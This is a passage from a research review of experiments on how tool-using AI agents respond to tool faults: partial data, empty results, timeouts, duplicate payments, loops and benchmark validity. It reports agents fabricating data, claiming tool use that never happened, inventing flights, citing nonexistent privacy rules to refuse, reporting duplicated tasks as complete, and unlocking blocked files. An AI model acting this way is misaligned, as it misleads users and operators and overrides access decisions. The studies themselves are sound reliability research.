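In the main experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, agents honestly reported failure in 78.1 percent of runs in which the operating system refused access to a file. The harness stopped agents from changing the file's permissions, so they could often do little else. When the researchers lifted that block, DeepSeek-V4's success on these tasks rose from 9.7 to 81.9 percent, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0 to 4.2 percent. The files had no real owner who wanted them locked, but in a company, an agent that unlocks a file to finish its task might be overriding someone's deliberate decision.

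### Whether failed retries lead to invention

Kaynar and colleagues argue that agents that fabricate have usually taken bad data at face value as soon as it arrived and built an answer on it. They call this silent ingestion, and it is a form of silent acceptance. Less often, in their view, an agent repeats a failing call, fills its context with errors, nears its step limit and finally makes something up.

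The first evidence is how often agents retried a call that visibly failed. The table covers only persistent faults, and its last three columns show percentages of runs.

| Retries of the same failing call | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1 | 20.7 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0 | 11.9 | 69.0 |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 82.2 |

The bottom row has the least fabrication, which suggests that repeated failure did not drive agents to invent data. Agents that kept trying mostly ended by saying that they could not get the data.

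The table is much weaker as evidence for silent ingestion. It counts retries only of calls that failed visibly, which leaves out calls that returned partial or badly formed data. Runs with such data therefore land in the top row almost regardless of what the agent did. Kaynar and colleagues counted repeats of those calls separately. In 554 of 609 such runs the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8 percent of the 554 ended in fabrication. Without these runs, the top row would have about 770 runs and a fabrication rate of roughly 16 percent. For refused access and missing log-ins, the rate stayed between 11 and 15 percent however often the agent retried. Much of the pattern in the table therefore comes from the difference between partial data and open errors, which the results by fault type already showed.

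The study also cannot show whether repeating a call that returned partial data would help, because only 55 runs did so more than once and the tool degraded the data again each time.

A second experiment is more convincing because it varied only the content of the faulty result. In 27 tasks, the fault affected the same call to the same tool for the same length of time, but the tool returned a misleading part of the data, a valid but empty result, or a plain statement that the data was unavailable.

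| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| Empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| Plain denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Only the payload varied, so it must have caused the difference. The share of honest failures barely moved, and correct answers replaced the fabrications that disappeared. A plain denial seems to have mainly led agents to use the other source of the data, as the tasks were designed to allow. If there had been no other source, as in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, a denial could only have increased the share of honest failures.

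The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 percent of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37 and 33 percent, respectively. A model that fabricates that often after a clear denial may have problems largely unrelated to the fault. The results tables of Kaynar and colleagues also omit the runs with no fault. Between 6 and 26 percent of the reported runs ended in fabrication, and some of these errors might have occurred even with working tools.

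The graders in the payload experiment also saw only final answers, so they couldn't distinguish an agent that suspected the table was incomplete and added it up anyway from one that suspected nothing. Silent ingestion is a plausible explanation, and the earlier findings that agents seldom notice wrong values support it, but this experiment shows only that misleading content produces more false answers than a denial does.

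In the main experiment, the agents wrote out their reasoning before each action. When the researchers removed that step, fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent while correct answers stayed level (45.6 and 45.5 percent), so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures. With partial data, fabrication rose from 38 to 52 percent. Kaynar and colleagues think this is because writing gives the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete. That may be right, but fabrication rose for every fault, including those with explicit error messages, so written reasoning seems to help agents admit failure in general as well as spot incomplete data.

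This appears to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models noticed corrupted values less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Kraishan measured noticing across different models, while Kaynar's group changed the same agents and graded their answers. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) argues that strengthening a model's reasoning makes it more prone to tool hallucination, such as claiming to use a tool when no suitable one exists. That is a different mistake from trusting an incomplete table, and a model could easily improve on one and get worse on the other.

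### Cuts that show

The harness can make a tool result incomplete by shortening it before the model sees it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Its harness had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third, and each cut left broken data in the JSON format that programs couldn't parse. Two of the seven agent frameworks the paper surveyed cut results in the same way.

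In a controlled experiment, these cuts led the agent to make 43 percent more tool calls and use twice the computation, but it still found the right answer when it had another way to reach it. It is not known whether the cuts also lowered accuracy in the real system. A result that stops in the middle of a record looks damaged, which could explain why the agent went looking for more, whereas the half table of revenue consisted of complete rows. The 3.5 percent dishonest rate for visibly truncated responses in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, although those tasks were much simpler.

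### Empty results and failed searches

An empty result, like the null in the refund example, doesn't always mean something broke. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models routine requests for company records. The tools always returned a success status and either an empty list, a null, an unfamiliar error code or a record containing only an identifier. Of the 396 runs that produced a usable answer, 56.6 percent counted as fabrication and 43.2 percent as honest.

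Most of these fabrications were not invented records. In one, the agent told the user that no profile data was available for a certain customer. In a run counted as honest, the agent said that it was unable to retrieve the profile and that the data might not be available. The first reply means that the record does not exist, while the second leaves open the possibility that the look-up failed. But when a tool reports success and returns an empty list, "no data available" is a reasonable conclusion. It is less reasonable after an unfamiliar error code, which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often treated as a sign that no data existed.

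Sethi and colleagues also count an agent as fabricating if it turns missing data into zero or "none", but they found fabrication in only 8.1 percent of cases with empty results. The two studies used different models, judges and requests. In Sethi and colleagues' benchmark, the user asks for a specific value that ought to exist, such as a stock level, so an empty reply looks more suspicious. Neither figure shows how often agents misread empty results in general.

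Searches add another complication because the agent may already know the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) started with 557 questions and deleted the passages that answered them from a searchable copy of Wikipedia. An ordinary search tool still returned the five closest passages, though none of them answered the question. Every agent gave many wrong answers, and 65 percent of these copied a phrase from one of the irrelevant passages.

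The researchers then replaced the passages with an empty list, or with a notice that the search had found no reliable results and that the index might not hold the information. Qwen3-8B declined to answer 86 to 97 percent of the questions after an empty list. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 25 percent in one set of questions and 72 percent in the other. The newest models in the test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined fewer than 5 percent even after the notice. They answered from memory and were right about 39 percent of the time. The rest of their answers were mostly wrong or hedged, though the strict automatic scoring probably counted some correct answers as wrong.

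Sethi and colleagues found no dishonesty when failures were signalled, but they asked about fictional accounts, which the model could not know from memory. With public facts, the strongest models still answered after a clear notice that the search had failed. Users may want this if the agent says that it is relying on memory, but the scoring does not record whether it did.

Search-R1, a small model trained to search and rewarded only for matching the right answer, behaved worse. In 72 percent of the wrong answers it gave after a refusal, its reasoning included a finding that no search had returned. It once wrote "I found out that" after four refusals in a row.

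*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a similar invention by a deployed travel agent. In one test dialogue the flight search never ran, so no flights reached the model. When the user asked for flights under 30,000 points, the model made no tool calls and listed two invented flights, UA123 for 25,000 points and DL789 for 28,000. The user then raised the limit to 87,499 points, and the model added three more, each from a different airline. A proper search would have returned 74 rows. In a version of the system that did not rely on the model to write out the table, the missing search produced an empty table, and the user could see that something had gone wrong.

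### False reasons for refusing

An agent can also withhold an answer and mislead the user about why. Singh looked for replies that blamed a policy, privacy rule or lack of authorisation when neither the system prompt nor the tool's description contained such a restriction. With a neutral prompt, this happened in 1 of 396 runs (0.25 percent). Singh then added a standard safety instruction to put user privacy and data security first and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. The rate rose to 3.95 percent (15 of 380 runs), with increases for all four models.

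Nine of the 15 false refusals involved the medical records tool, and the rest involved contracts, user profiles or staff records. None involved stock levels or account transactions. In one run, a user asked for a patient's allergy history, the tool returned no usable data, and the agent replied that privacy and security protocols prevented it from accessing medical records. The user would conclude that asking again is pointless. An operator reading the reply would think the agent was following a rule and might never learn that the database was down.

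These reasons may not all have been false. The added instruction tells the agent to protect confidential information, and a medical record is confidential. Singh argues that the instruction doesn't forbid this particular look-up, and that the agent had made it. A larger problem is that the experiment has no runs in which the tool worked. Some models might refuse to read out a medical record under that prompt even if the tool returned it, in which case the broken tool would have had little to do with the refusal.

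Sethi and colleagues also found such refusals rare, with 12 in 688 runs under the neutral prompt and one under the deployment prompt. Their definition is broader and includes false claims about what the tool can do.

### When the tool does return a usable value

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether agents ignore or embellish a tool's result when nothing is missing from it. The benchmark has 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate that require a tool, and 250 that don't. For the 750, the tool returns a usable value that differs from the one a model probably remembers. In the example given to the judges, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 while the model's training data suggests about $180. An agent that answers $180 has ignored the result, and one that reports $247.83 along with an analyst rating the tool never returned has invented output.

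Ignoring a tool's result and inventing tool output were both uncommon. Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 ignored the result on 0.7 to 5.5 percent of the questions, while Llama-3.1-70B did so on 11.2 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 30.4 percent. All 19 invented output on between 0.1 and 2.4 percent. The models failed to make a valid call much more often, on 12 to 29 percent of the questions. Grok-4.3, the best of them, called the right tool and used its result faithfully on 86.3 percent. The automatic raters agreed only moderately on which results an agent had ignored, so small differences between models mean little.

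The prompts probably helped keep the rates low. The finance prompt describes the tool's output as ground truth even when it looks surprising, forbids invented values, and tells the model to say so directly if a result is empty. Sethi and colleagues did not find these instructions in the prompts of real frameworks, so the low rates may not carry over to agents that run without them.

Two small models that Soni left out of the main comparison, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no valid tool calls on these questions. For mistral-7b, this may be partly because the software that reads the model's calls failed to recognise them. Neither model received a tool result, but several of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures.

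The scoring rewards agents that repeat whatever the tool returns, because the benchmark always treats the tool's output as correct. A refund agent that accepted $48 as the price of the headphones would pass. The prompt allows the agent to add that a value looks odd, but only after reporting it.

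## Experiments with errors and timeouts: retries, loops and duplicate actions

After a signalled failure, the agent has to choose between retrying, correcting the call, switching to another tool and stopping. If the refund agent's price look-up times out, retrying it takes a few seconds, but retrying a payment that timed out may pay the customer twice. Experiments on errors therefore test whether agents give up on calls that would have worked on a retry, and whether they repeat actions that have already happened.

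### Which errors deserve a retry

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by what the agent should do next. After a temporary failure, such as a dropped connection, the agent should repeat the call. After a fixable one, such as an edit that fails because the text to replace is empty, it should change the argument. If the service demands an access token that the agent doesn't have, the agent should stop and tell the user. Other errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Switching to another tool mostly matters for persistent errors, which models in ToolMaze overcame much less often than temporary ones.

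Agents often don't retry when they should. Woo and colleagues measured how often six open models repeated a call after a temporary error. Five of them did so in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did.

Woo and colleagues then tested whether the way an error reaches the model changes what it does. In one variant, they added a sentence of guidance to the tool result containing the error, such as that repeating the same call should work after a temporary failure. In other variants, they wrote a note with the failed call, the error and the same guidance. They either added the note after the failed exchange as a new user message or replaced the exchange with it. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using software that gives identical output on every rerun, so chance variation can't explain a difference between variants.

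Llama models were much worse at deciding whether to stop when the failed exchange was missing. Keeping the exchange and adding the note in a new message avoided this problem, though it wasn't the best variant for every model. On ToolMaze tasks with signalled errors, this variant raised success by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, where most signalled faults already had little effect on the outcome.

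Because the guidance spells out the right action, these gains show how well models follow advice but give little evidence of whether they can diagnose an error alone. The software had to guess each error's type from its wording, and a program that knew the exact type did even better.

Rate limits, where a service temporarily refuses further requests, may be harder for agents than timeouts, but the evidence is thin. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) injected faults into simulated scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping tasks. Agents completed 79 of 80 runs (98.75 percent) when timeouts were the only fault and 75 of 80 (93.75 percent) when rate limits were. Gupta reports that agents abandoned rate-limited tasks instead of retrying, but a difference of four runs could be due to chance.

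Gupta also compared two agent designs. Agents that only alternated reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both old by now. In this set-up a timed-out call never reaches the tool, so a retry is always safe, but in real use the call may have reached the tool before timing out, and a retry could repeat the action.

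### Why a timeout leaves the outcome unknown

Suppose the refund agent has the right price and asks the payment service to send the customer $84. Thirty seconds later the harness returns a timeout. The request may never have reached the service, the service may have paid but its reply got lost, or the service may still be processing the payment. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases. The table shows how much the customer ends up with.

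| What happened to the first request | Agent stops | Agent sends it again without a key | Agent sends it again with the first request's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never arrived | $0 | $84 | $84 |
| The service paid, but the reply got lost | $84 | $168 | $84 |
| The service is still working on it | $84 | $168 | $84 |

The last column relies on an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request. The agent attaches a label such as `refund-10482` to the first request, and the service stores it with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored outcome without paying again. Stripe, a payments company, rejects a repeated key if the request details differ, so an agent that resent the request with the amount changed to $48 would get an error.

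An idempotency key protects the customer from a duplicate action only if the agent sends the same key with the first request and the retry. If the first request had no key or a different one, the service can't connect the two. Services also delete keys after a time, which ends the protection.

### How often agents repeat an action

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) built a test environment called Limbo to measure this. It simulates six services, including billing, email and social media, and has twelve kinds of task, such as billing several customers or announcing a software release. Limbo introduces faults into actions that change something. It records every effect, so scoring doesn't require a second model to judge the agent. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

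The table gives the percentage of faulted runs with a duplicate action for six of the nine models. The first column covers lost replies, error messages for actions that had gone through, and batches that stopped halfway. In all of these cases, the agent could have found out what happened by checking.

| Model | Looking would settle it | First request still in progress | Network delivered the request twice |
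|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |

The strongest models almost never duplicated an action after a lost reply, because they checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Checking didn't reliably prevent duplicates when the first request was still in progress. The agent found no sign of the action and resent the request, and then both requests took effect. Of the 297 runs in which the agent resent the request within a minute of the timeout, 69 percent ended in a duplicate. In another 123 runs the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and all of them ended in a duplicate. Nearly all of these 123 agents were using look-ups that return delayed results. They waited for the documented delay, counting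 from the error, but that was too soon for an action that took effect late to show up.

The last column is nearly the same for every model because the agent receives an ordinary success and has no reason to act. Only a key on the original request can prevent the second effect, so the 74 percent figure mostly reflects how many of Limbo's actions don't accept one.

Agents caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether an action had gone through. The six strongest models duplicated 13 percent of these actions, compared with 28 to 31 percent of actions they could check but that had no protection against repeats. When they couldn't check, they usually asked the simulated human operator, who knew what had happened. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a user reading only the final answer would rarely learn of the duplicate.

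The instructions in Limbo end with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the weaker and faster models caused markedly more duplicate actions, while the strongest were unaffected. Limbo's percentages apply only to runs in which the fault occurred. Li chose a delay of 90 seconds for late requests, and the experiment does not measure how often real services behave that way.

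### Checking before retrying

The software around a tool can check whether an action has happened, so that the check doesn't depend on the model. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, wrote a wrapper that checks the system's state after an unclear error and resends the action only if it hasn't happened. The wrapper also attaches a key to each request. They tested it with Gemini Flash-Lite on two simulated tasks, with 25 runs per setting. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message.

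On that task, the agent without the wrapper repeated an action in 20 percent of runs when faults were rare, 44 percent at a medium rate and 72 percent when they were frequent. With the wrapper, the figures were 0, 16 and 20 percent. The wrapper would probably help an ordinary agent less, because the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

Mansoor and colleagues also tested a version that checks but never retries. It completed about 80 percent of tasks, against 72 percent for the full wrapper, which also retries, and 58 percent for the agent that only retried. The gap between the two checking versions is small for a test of this size, but it makes sense that retrying helped so little, since each retry is another chance for a fault or a duplicate action.

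Li tested a more elaborate wrapper on four models. It checks before a retry, adds keys where the service accepts them, and waits out the documented look-up delay. It removed every duplicate after lost replies, misleading errors and half-finished batches. It did not help when the first request was still in progress, where the duplicate rate went from 61 to 68 percent.

Li proves that checking can't solve this case. If an agent always gets the customer paid within a time T of the timeout, even when the first payment request is lost, it must resend a lost request before T is up. But the first request may have arrived and take effect only after a delay δ, and look-ups may show a payment λ seconds late. If δ > T + λ, every look-up up to the moment of resending gives the same result as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore resends in this situation too, and the customer is paid twice,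 receiving $168 in total.

The agent can avoid this problem if it knows the longest time Δ that a request can take. It can then wait for Δ + λ, check whether the request took effect, and resend only if it finds nothing. With delays fixed at 90 seconds, a wrapper that assumed a limit of two minutes produced exactly the right effects in 99 percent of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a wrapper that assumed a limit of one hour did so in only 84 percent of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes.

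Keys worked better and added almost no time. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98 percent of the faulted runs, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key and from two that made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one.

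The choice of harness made little difference in Li's tests, except when Li added automatic retries that were hidden from the model. Many software libraries retry failed requests this way. With these retries, the share of runs with exactly the right effects fell from 72 to 50 percent.

### Whether the retry was justified

An agent can resend a payment without a key and get away with it because the first request happened to fail. A benchmark that looks only at the result would count this as a success. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score the decision itself, using this rule:

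AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): [Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)]

Here a is the proposed retry, o is what the agent has seen, c is what the service guarantees, and W(o, c) is the set of situations that fit both. A retry is justified if a key protects it, or if the first attempt has ended without effect in every situation in W(o, c). In the refund example, the look-up shows no payment but may be out of date, so its result fits all three rows of the payment table and only a retry with the original key is justified.

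In the first experiment, the model made one decision after a timeout on a software task, such as creating a bug report. The prompt explained how keys work, gave the original key and warned that the look-up could be out of date. Some prompts also listed a second, useless key. GPT-5.6 Luna retried correctly in all 40 cases without the second key and in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called the same key a "Candidate recovery key", Luna retried correctly in only 10 of 40 cases, used the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra retried correctly in every case.

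A log that mixes up two requests could give an agent a misleading label like this, though Liu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. Similar wordings gave the same pattern, with 27 correct retries out of 120 for "recovery key" labels and 113 out of 120 for neutral ones.

The second experiment offered no key, only an unreliable look-up. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 139 of 144 cases when "retry" wasn't the first option on the list, and in 38 of 48 when it was. GPT-5.4 showed a similar drop, from 112 of 144 to 27 of 48. The prompts didn't explain why the look-up was unreliable, so Liu and colleagues make no claim about which choice was better. It is still worrying that the models so readily resent an action without protection, and that the order of a list affected how often they did it.

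A single decision may not predict what a model does over a whole task. In a separate control by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 cases. In Limbo, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, the same model caused duplicates in 65 percent of runs with a late request. The tasks and settings differ, but one possible reason is that an agent may hold back at first and then resend a few steps later.

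### Preventing a duplicate without learning what happened

Keys stop the customer from receiving two payments, but the shop may still not know whether it has paid. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested software that carries out an agent's actions, crashing it at chosen moments. The full version of the software writes each action to a permanent record before sending it, attaches a key, and queries the target system after a crash to find out what happened.

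Across 200 crashes and repeated requests, the full version caused no repeated effects, while each of three simpler versions caused 117. Xu then switched off only the step that queries the target system. This caused no duplicates, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. In the refund example, the customer would have received the correct $84, but the accounts entry and the confirmation email would be delayed until someone found out whether the refund had gone through.

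Resending the request with the same key until the service answers would also resolve the uncertainty. Li proves that this works if the service honours its keys. Xu's software more cautiously marked an unfinished action as ambiguous when the same request came in again.

Some actions need no key to prevent duplicates. In a further test with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a status change that required the case to be in a particular state first. A payment service could likewise prevent duplicate refunds by refusing to refund an order already marked "refunded".

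The safer, full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When Xu made it fail to save its evidence, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved instead of marking them as finished. All the trials reused 96 recorded model responses, and no model reacted to a fault, so the results apply only to the software. They come from a single system on one machine at a time, with a target that Xu also built.

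### Three kinds of repetition

People use the word "loop" for several kinds of behaviour with very different costs:

- A useful retry repeats a call that can now succeed. The price look-up times out, and the second attempt returns $84.
- Varied but futile retries change the arguments when the fault lies elsewhere. The database is down, and the agent tries the order number, then the customer's name, then the email address.
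- Identical repeats send the same call and get the same result. The agent requests a price, receives null and requests it again, several times over.

Kraishan counted how often agents called the same tool three or more times in a row after a fault. This happened in 22.2 percent of trials with a corrupted value, 21.4 percent with a timeout, 17.6 percent with a renamed argument and 12.5 percent with a missing tool. Three identical calls in a row were rarer, at 0.8 to 1.8 percent, so agents that repeated a tool usually changed the arguments.

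These figures don't show how many of the varied calls were futile. An agent that opens three files also calls the same tool three times, and Kraishan gives no comparable rate for runs without a fault. The low share of identical calls also partly reflects the design, because each fault clears after one call and a second identical call would normally succeed. With the persistent faults that Kaynar and colleagues used, agents retried the same failing call three or more times in about 8 percent of runs.

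In Kraishan's trials, faults added few steps to a run. A timeout added about half a step, a missing tool about one and a half, and a renamed argument nearly two. Between 25 and 32 percent of trials with a fault ended at the limit of 15 tool calls, compared with 23 percent of trials without one.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition: a step is part of a loop if the agent made the same call earlier in the run and received the same result. In one example, the tool works correctly, but the agent searches a grid for servers it hasn't visited, gets the coordinates of one, doesn't mark it as visited and runs the same search twice more. The definition would also count some sensible behaviour as looping, such as retrying a look-up that timed out and getting a second timeout.

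In all six models that Chen and colleagues compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them, with average failure rates of 59.5 and 33.4 percent. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 48 and 12 percent. Looping runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also took 10.5 more actions on average. Harder tasks probably lead to both loops and failure, and a longer run has more chances to repeat something, so these results don't prove that loops cause failure.

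Chen and colleagues trained models on examples of their own loops, teaching them to prefer the action that had eventually ended the loop. The share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent, and the average run shrank from 15 steps to fewer than 5. Its success rate stayed about the same, at 25.1 percent before training and 25.9 percent after, so this model seems to have looped mostly on tasks it would have failed anyway. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

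Loops became more common when the harness summarised older parts of the conversation to save space. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs with its full history and in 57.3 percent with summaries. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 summarised histories and removed the record of the latest tool call from a copy of each. The model repeated that call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was included and in 48.8 percent when it was removed. Models are probably just as likely to repeat a failed call that is missing from the history, which may be another reason to keep the failed exchange, as Woo and colleagues did.

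Keeping the record of earlier calls isn't enough to prevent repeats, however. In a quarter of the summarised runs, the model repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the conversation. Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that refuses repeated calls and returns the earlier result. The model still proposed repeated calls in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the filter.

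### Loops that nothing stops

The experiments all cap the number of tool calls, so a looping agent eventually stops. Outside the laboratory, whether it stops depends on the code around the model. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, wrote a program that searches an agent's source code for paths that can keep calling a model or a tool without any effective limit. It flagged 74 places in 6,549 public projects. After checking them by hand, the researchers confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

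One of these was in Bisheng, an open-source platform for building applications on language models. Part of its code calls the model, and if the model asks for a web search, the code adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model keeps asking for tools, with no limit on rounds or time. Each call costs more than the last because the conversation keeps growing. A model that works properly stops after a search or two, so a developer might never notice the problem in testing.

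Popular agent frameworks offer limits, such as LangChain's maximum number of iterations, LangGraph's recursion limit and the OpenAI Agents SDK's maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave these settings out, choose values that don't work or put the limit around the wrong part of the code. A better model would enter such loops less often, but only a limit in the code guarantees that a search that keeps failing will stop. The limit also has to cover retries, because code that automatically resends a payment can cause duplicates that are never reported to the model.

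The 47 projects are fewer than 1 percent of those scanned. The figure excludes loops in which the agent merely makes no progress, because a program can't detect those from the code alone. It also doesn't show how often any of the 68 paths has run out of control in use.

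## How sound the experiments are, and whether they hold for newer models

A fault-injection experiment can mislead if the agent never encounters the fault, if it would have failed anyway, or if the judge scores the run incorrectly. Researchers have measured all three problems, and changing the judge alone can shrink a large effect to almost nothing.

### Faults that never reach the agent

If the refund agent just pays the $84 that the customer mentions in an email, it would pass every test that breaks the price look-up, because it never uses that tool.

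Kraishan's timeouts and corrupted values hit whichever call came next, and took effect in 99 and 97 percent of trials. The missing tool and the renamed argument could take effect only when the agent called one particular tool, and did so in 71 and 74 percent. Kraishan drops the trials in which the fault never took effect, which leaves mostly agents that took the expected route. The 39.9 percent recovery rate after a missing tool comes from the trials that were kept, while the 63.3 percent baseline comes from all fault-free runs, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Kaynar and colleagues keep the 118 of 2,100 runs in which the fault never occurred, which probably makes their faults look a little milder than they were.

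Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, put faults between agents and 25 working MCP servers. In 55 of the 450 runs, no fault fired, and excluding those runs increases the drop in the average task score from 60 to 67 percent. In 17 of the 55, the agent called no tool and still got a passable score for its answer. One agent did unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. The conversions may well have been right, but the run didn't test how the agent handles a broken converter.

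The most extreme case is in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). The paper changed one argument in an agent's first tool call, so that a request for the weather in London, for example, became a request for Manchester. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave wrong answers in 94.9 percent of runs without the change and 95.4 percent with it. This small difference is not evidence that the model can handle the fault, because it executed no tool in 165 of the 175 runs with the change. The model tended to write a tool call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness and 93.5 percent when it used its built-in calling format.

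### Identical runs that end differently

In Kraishan's experiment, two runs without faults ended in the same state less than two-thirds of the time. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. When Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice at that setting, about 15 percent of the labels differed.

Running every task both with and without the fault makes it possible to separate the fault's effect from errors that vary between runs, which faulted runs alone cannot do. Gurram had 1,085 such pairs. In 286 of them the agent was wrong only with the altered argument, and in 47 it was wrong only without it. If the alteration had no effect, the two numbers should be about equal. The estimated increase in the error rate is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or 22 percentage points.

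### Step limits and simulated tools

The experiments limit the steps or time of each run, so the scoring has to classify runs that don't finish. Kaynar and colleagues allow 20 steps and count a run that produces no answer as an honest failure. This affects one of their main results, that 82.2 percent of agents that retried a failing call three or more times ended in honest failure. Some of those agents may have run out of steps without telling the user anything.

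Most of the tools are simulated, mainly so that the researcher can work out the right answer. When Gurram replayed 10,396 stored tool results through the simulator, they all matched except for the dates in weather forecasts. But a simulated tool behaves only as its designer imagined. In a small comparison, Gurram had four OpenAI models do the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. The models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8 percent of the simulated runs and 11.6 percent of the real ones, which is no clear difference. This is reassuring for the findings on invented tool use, but Gurram doesn't treat it as a check on the injection experiments.

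Iannillo and colleagues tried to make the faults realistic. They used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and injected faults in roughly the proportions people had reported. About 71 percent of the mix is error messages, 19 percent is wrong or malformed content without an error, and 10 percent is delays and calls that never return. Bug reports over-represent persistent faults, which are easier to reproduce, and presumably miss wrong values that nobody noticed. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent, so the study provides almost no evidence about failures that clear up.

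### Whether the agent had any evidence of the fault

If the refund agent's payment tool reports success without paying, and the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way, the agent has passed on a false statement. This doesn't show whether it ignored a warning, since it may have looked up the order, seen no refund and claimed success anyway, or it may never have looked up the order.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, built a test around this difference. They call a run an adoption if the agent treats the false information as true at least once. They then compare T_E, when the agent has received enough evidence to refute the fault, with T_S, when it first uses the affected fact. An adoption supports the claim that the agent relied on a fault despite the evidence only if T_E comes before T_S.

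The benchmark has 120 cases from simulated shop and airline tasks. In building it, He and colleagues included only cases for which they had found a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would expose the fault in time. They tested each model only on tasks it had solved without a fault, and ran the five models 1,191 times with faults. In one of the four types of fault, the airline tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't, and the agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. The table shows when agents received evidence of the fault in the main set of runs.

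| Model | Before first use | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Agents adopted the false success message in 101 of the 141 runs (72 percent), but in most of those runs they had not checked the reservation in time, so they had no contrary evidence to ignore. In 84 runs the agent saw the unchanged reservation too late or never, and it passed on the false message every time. In the other 57 runs the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation, and it still passed on the false message in 17 (30 percent).

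Small features of the set-up can change whether agents recheck information. In a follow-up, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation. Agents then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

Agents don't always use the evidence in front of them, however. In another type of fault, the tool returned a reservation whose return date had been moved earlier, and the outbound date in the same record was enough to show the mistake. All 149 agents accepted the wrong date. This fits the earlier finding that agents respond to error signals much more than to content. An agent that rereads a record is probably already checking for something, whereas one that receives two incompatible dates in a single result has to notice the conflict unprompted.

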